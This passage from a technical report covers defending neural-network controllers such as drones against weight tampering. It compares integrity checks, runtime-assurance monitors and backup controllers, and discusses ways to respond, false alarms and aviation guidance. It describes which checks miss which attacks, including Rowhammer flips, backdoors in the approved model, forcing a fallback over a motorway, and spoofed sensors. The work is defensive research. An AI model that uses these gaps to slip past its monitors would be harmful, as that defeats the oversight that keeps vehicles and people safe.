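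Across five language models, the flip produced the attacker's chosen output nearly 100% of the time. The attacker still has to cause the flip while the model is generating an answer. The model's weights never change, and without the flip it behaves normally. An accelerator that adds tags to its intermediate values, as MGX and Securator do, could detect the flip if the tags also covered the cache.

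### Which checks detect which threats

The table assumes that each check covers every layer and that its reference value is safe. "Partly" means the check detects some cases but misses others. The ABFT column is for 8-bit layers with sums stored from the approved model. The last column covers power measurements and test inputs with known answers, both compared on a separate machine.

| Threat | Additive checksum | CRC | Cryptographic hash or MAC | Parity in the weights | ABFT | Test inputs or power |
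|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips in the weights | Partly | Detected | Detected | Partly | Detected | Partly |
| Weight changes chosen to pass the check | Partly, with a secret key | Not detected | Detected | Partly | Not detected | Partly |
| Backdoor already in the approved model | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Changed program or faulty arithmetic | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Partly | Partly |
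| Attacker controls the software that runs the check | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Partly |
| Weights changed only between check and use | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Partly | Not detected |
| Altered intermediate values | Not detected | Not detected | Partly, if tags cover them | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
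| Manipulated input | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

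## What should the system do when a check fails?

The system should stop acting on the altered layer's results and load a verified clean copy. If it can't safely wait for the copy, a simpler controller that doesn't use the network has to take over. A failed check shows that the weights have changed but not how much harm the change does, so the best response depends on what the network controls and how long the system can manage without it.

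### A primary controller and a backup

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone around obstacles at 15 metres per second. In the runtime assurance described in the first section, the network is the primary controller, and a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup controller run alongside it. The most common version is called the Simplex architecture. In the drone system described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the sensor data and compute commands, and the switch normally passes on the primary controller's commands. When the monitor detects a violation, the switch passes on the backup's commands instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the network's authority rather than verifying the network.

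The switch has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. If the drone is flying at 15 metres per second and its backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so switching 20 metres from a wall is too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses "recoverable" for states from which the backup can keep the system safe.

To stay within the recoverable states, the monitor can calculate what would happen if the network kept control for one more interval and the backup then took over. With ten checks per second, the drone covers up to 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at least 24 metres from the wall. With one check per second, it must switch at least 37.5 metres away.

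The fallback has to suit both the aircraft and its surroundings. A drone with rotors can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as its safe backup. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in a river, and the operators lost almost 350.

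### Layer checks and behaviour monitors

Many runtime monitors check a system's behaviour rather than its stored data. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), tested one in a flight simulator, on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The monitor typically runs once or ten times per second. It checks that the estimates are within range and raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts more than ten seconds. The fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

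A layer check can feed the same switch. The table compares the two kinds of monitor, assuming the layer check hashes every layer.

| Event | Layer check | Behaviour monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped sign bit makes the aircraft veer off | Detects the flip | Detects the deviation once it is large or long enough |
| Rowhammer places a backdoor, but its trigger has not appeared | Detects it | Misses it |
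| A flipped low bit hardly affects the output | Detects it | Misses it |
| An insect covers part of the camera lens | Misses it | May detect the effect |
| A backdoor in the approved model becomes active | Misses it | May detect the effect |

A behaviour monitor is weaker if it relies on the network's own estimates. If altered weights make the network output a heading error near zero for every picture, the heading rule will never raise an alarm, even as the aircraft leaves the runway. A layer check would detect the altered weights. The design by He and colleagues allows a comparison with an independent sensor, which might detect them too.

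A layer check may be too slow to prevent a collision. The continuous scan described in the cost section, which uses one hash for a 12 MB model, can take 24 seconds to detect a change, and the drone flies 360 metres in that time. The behaviour monitor has to keep the drone in a recoverable state throughout, so that the backup can take over safely whenever the layer check raises an alarm.

### Protecting the monitor

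*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switching logic run correctly. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts both on an FPGA, separate from the primary controller's processor, because malware can take over even a trusted controller. Stuxnet did this when it reprogrammed industrial equipment.

De Niz (2020) argues in *Runtime-Assurance for AI* that memory protection alone isn't enough, because a correct command can still come too late. In his drone example, a missed deadline leads to a crash. He therefore adds a protected timer, which triggers a safe command if the untrusted software hasn't produced a command in time.

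A layer checker can regularly send the switch a message confirming that the weights have passed, and the switch can treat a missing message as a failed check. An attacker then gains little by stopping the checker. The messages must carry a MAC or travel over a separate wire, since the attacker could otherwise forge them.

Whether a broken monitor should trigger the backup depends on whether a person or the network is in control. The F-16's collision avoidance system does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The F-16's pilot is still in control in that case, but on an unpiloted drone the same rule would leave the network in control with no working monitor.

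The backup also has to be independent of whatever damaged the primary controller. A second copy of the network in the same DRAM is exposed to the same Rowhammer attack. Separate memory reduces that risk, but the copy still contains any backdoor that was in the approved model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about design faults and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

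### Five ways to respond

| Response | What it requires | Main drawback | Use on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the network | A safe state without it | The task stops | On the ground, or in the air with a backup |
| Reload a clean copy | A verified copy in other memory | Takes time | While hovering |
| Zero the damaged group | A check that locates the change | Lowers accuracy | Until the clean copy is ready |
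| Repair the bits | An error-correcting code | Too many flips can cause a wrong repair | For a few random errors |
| Hand over to the backup | An independent controller | Limited performance | When waiting would be unsafe |

Reloading is the best lasting repair because it restores the network that the developers tested. If storage delivers 40 MB per second, reloading a 12 MB model takes 0.3 seconds, while the drone flies 4.5 metres. If the check identifies the altered layer and the model has 20 equal layers, reloading that layer takes 15 milliseconds. The device should verify the stored copy before using it, since someone may have changed that too. If the same location fails again, the memory may be defective or under attack, and the device should move the layer elsewhere or keep the backup in control.

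Reloading a clean copy of the layer doesn't correct any errors the altered network already made in the drone's map, such as adding false obstacles or leaving out real ones. The drone should therefore discard everything it derived from the network's outputs since the layer last passed its check. Saving the altered bytes before overwriting them would help investigators tell radiation damage from an attack.

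The switch then needs a rule for returning control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, and latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An integrity alarm should latch because the drone may be hovering safely while the weights are still wrong, and an unlatched switch would then return control to the altered network. A suitable release condition is that the reloaded weights have passed the check.

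He and Schumann add in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024) that the switch to a backup controller must avoid sudden jolts and repeated switching between fallbacks. Their design can phase out the old controller gradually. After an integrity alarm, however, a gradual change would keep using commands from the altered network. It would be safer to start from the last command issued before the alarm and limit how fast the backup can change it, although that command may already be wrong if the check runs only at intervals.

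### How well zeroing works in RADAR

RADAR (Li et al.) mentions halting, downloading a clean copy and switching to a secondary system, but describes them as slow. Zeroing the damaged group is immediate, and it works because most weights are small, so zero is usually much closer to the correct value than the flipped weight. In the row from the first section, flipping the sign bit of −3 raises the output from 118 to 1,398. Zeroing all three weights gives 0, which is still wrong but much closer to 118.

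The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet after an attack, using RADAR with interleaving. Without an attack, accuracy is 69.79%.

| | After 5 flips | After 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.66% | 0.18% |
| Zeroing, groups of 128 | 67.51% | 66.33% |
| Zeroing, groups of 256 | 66.15% | 64.96% |
| Zeroing, groups of 512 | 62.87% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract reports a recovered accuracy above 69% after ten flips, but these results match the conclusion's figure of above 60%.

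Zeroing ten groups of 512 removes only about 0.04% of the network's weights, yet accuracy ends 9.1 percentage points below normal. Missed flips may explain part of the loss, but the check missed few with any group size, so the extra loss with larger groups probably comes from the zeroed weights. The damage was greater in the smaller ResNet-20. Its accuracy was 90.15% before the attack, and after ten flips it recovered to 81.07% with groups of 8 but only 61.32% with groups of 32.

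Such a loss would be hard to accept for more than a moment in flight or on the road. At 30 pictures per second, a loss of 9.1 points means two or three more wrong answers every second. The average also doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one category, such as pedestrians. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation developers have to show that safety holds for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Average accuracy on test pictures can't show that.

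Zeroing also creates a new network that nobody has tested. It could still be useful for the fraction of a second before a clean copy is ready, particularly on a vehicle without a good backup. Developers would first have to test how the whole vehicle behaves with different groups set to zero.

### False alarms

Every unnecessary handover interrupts the flight and may carry a risk of its own. The output checks on floating-point layers are the most likely to cause them, because healthy hardware occasionally exceeds their calibrated thresholds. Suppose a check raises one false alarm per million matrix products, and the drone's network performs 100 products per inference and 30 inferences per second:

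100 × 30 = 3,000 products per second

1,000,000 / 3,000 ≈ 333 seconds

That is one false alarm about every five and a half minutes, or three to four in a 20-minute flight. To have only one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, the rate would have to fall to about one in 11 billion products. A higher threshold could achieve this but would miss more real errors. It would also be hard to calibrate, since the threshold discussed earlier came from only 20,000 products.

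The drone doesn't have to hand over control at the first alarm. It can repeat the product and hash the layer's weights:

- **The repeated result is different.** On hardware that normally repeats its results exactly, this points to a temporary arithmetic fault. The device can use the new result if it passes the check.
- **The result is the same, but the hash has changed.** The weights are wrong, and the device should reload them.
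- **The result and the hash are both unchanged.** The alarm was probably due to rounding, though a permanent circuit defect could look the same. Repeating the product on a different circuit would help to tell them apart.

Integer output checks and hashes avoid rounding errors. They can still raise an alarm on intact weights if a bit flips in the reference value or during the check, so rereading the layer before responding is worthwhile if time allows.

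An alarm can also be correct but not worth a handover. At the storm-peak error rate for aircraft memory given in the first section, a 12 MB model would get a flipped bit about every 80 minutes. Most of these flips do little harm, and the device can reload the affected layer without landing.

People may disable the protection if it interrupts them often. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

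### Forcing the fallback on purpose

An attacker who can't make the network misbehave may still be able to make it fail a check. Damaging a network requires choosing bits carefully, but flipping any bit in a hashed layer raises an alarm. A check that covers more bits therefore gives the attacker more ways to force a fallback. RADAR has a related weakness because it zeroes any group of weights that fails its check, so flipping one sign bit can erase 512 weights. Li and colleagues did not test this attack.

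Limits on repeated failures, such as SILK's, can make the problem worse. An attacker who can write to memory could perhaps cause 64 failures on purpose, which would lock the key and make the model unusable.

The attacker can also choose when to trigger the fallback, so it must be safe at every point of the route. If the drone's fallback is to land immediately, the attacker could trigger it above a motorway. A backup that can hover or fly to a known landing site is better than one that only descends. The response can also become stricter as failures accumulate. The drone could reload a layer after one failure, hover after several, and fly to a landing site on the backup controller if the failures continue.

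Behaviour monitors have the same problem, because an attacker who can push the system to the monitor's trigger point can trigger the switch. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this in mobile networks, where a monitor relies partly on measurements from phones. Attackers don't have to falsify these measurements, because they can create real congestion with their own phones and report it truthfully, so every authentication check passes.

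A monitor may also receive false measurements. Suppose the drone has two altimeters and the attacker controls one of them. If one shows 50 metres and the other 5 metres, the monitor cannot determine from these readings alone which is correct, so it has to risk either an unnecessary climb or a crash. With a third altimeter, it can reject the false reading because the two correct ones agree.

Al-Eryani proves a general form of this rule for measurements without noise. If an attacker controls any *q* measurements, the monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity even when any 2*q* measurements are removed. Measurements that the attacker can't influence relax this requirement. In the network he modelled, three such measurements let the monitor tolerate six corrupted measurements instead of two. A drone's designers can apply this by giving the monitor at least one sensor that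 the attacker can't reach.

### Aviation and automotive guidance

The standard closest to this architecture is ASTM F3269, which covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. According to He and Schumann, the standard treats an AI component's output as untrusted even when its inputs are trusted. Separately certified software monitors the component during flight, and a switch can hand control to a trusted fallback with more limited functions. A layer check would fit this design as an additional monitor.

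Older standards apply less directly, and He et al. name two, DO-178C for aviation software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Both require rigorous verification, but methods for verifying neural networks were still in their infancy in 2022. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes DO-178 as insufficient for AI, because developers derive conventional software from written requirements but train a network on data.

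In March 2024, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published more specific guidance, which it describes as a first set of objectives and not definitive. EASA says AI systems should be able to fail "safely and securely" under new kinds of attack. It expects developers to identify the security risks that affect safety, document how they address them and verify that the protections work. Its examples of attacks are manipulated inputs, altered data that changes a model's behaviour, and probing a model with chosen inputs. The objectives don't prescribe a checksum or hash for stored weights, or specify how often to check them.

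A layer check could still be one of the protections a developer documents. To verify it, the developer could flip bits in the drone's memory during test flights and see whether the alarm reaches the switch and the backup takes over in time. This would test the whole response, whereas most studies in the earlier sections measure only detection or accuracy after a repair.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, linked to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft extension of its guidance, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers advanced automation in which the human operator is remote or absent, as on the drone. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask developers how they will detect and manage cyber threats and unexpected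 behaviour after deployment.
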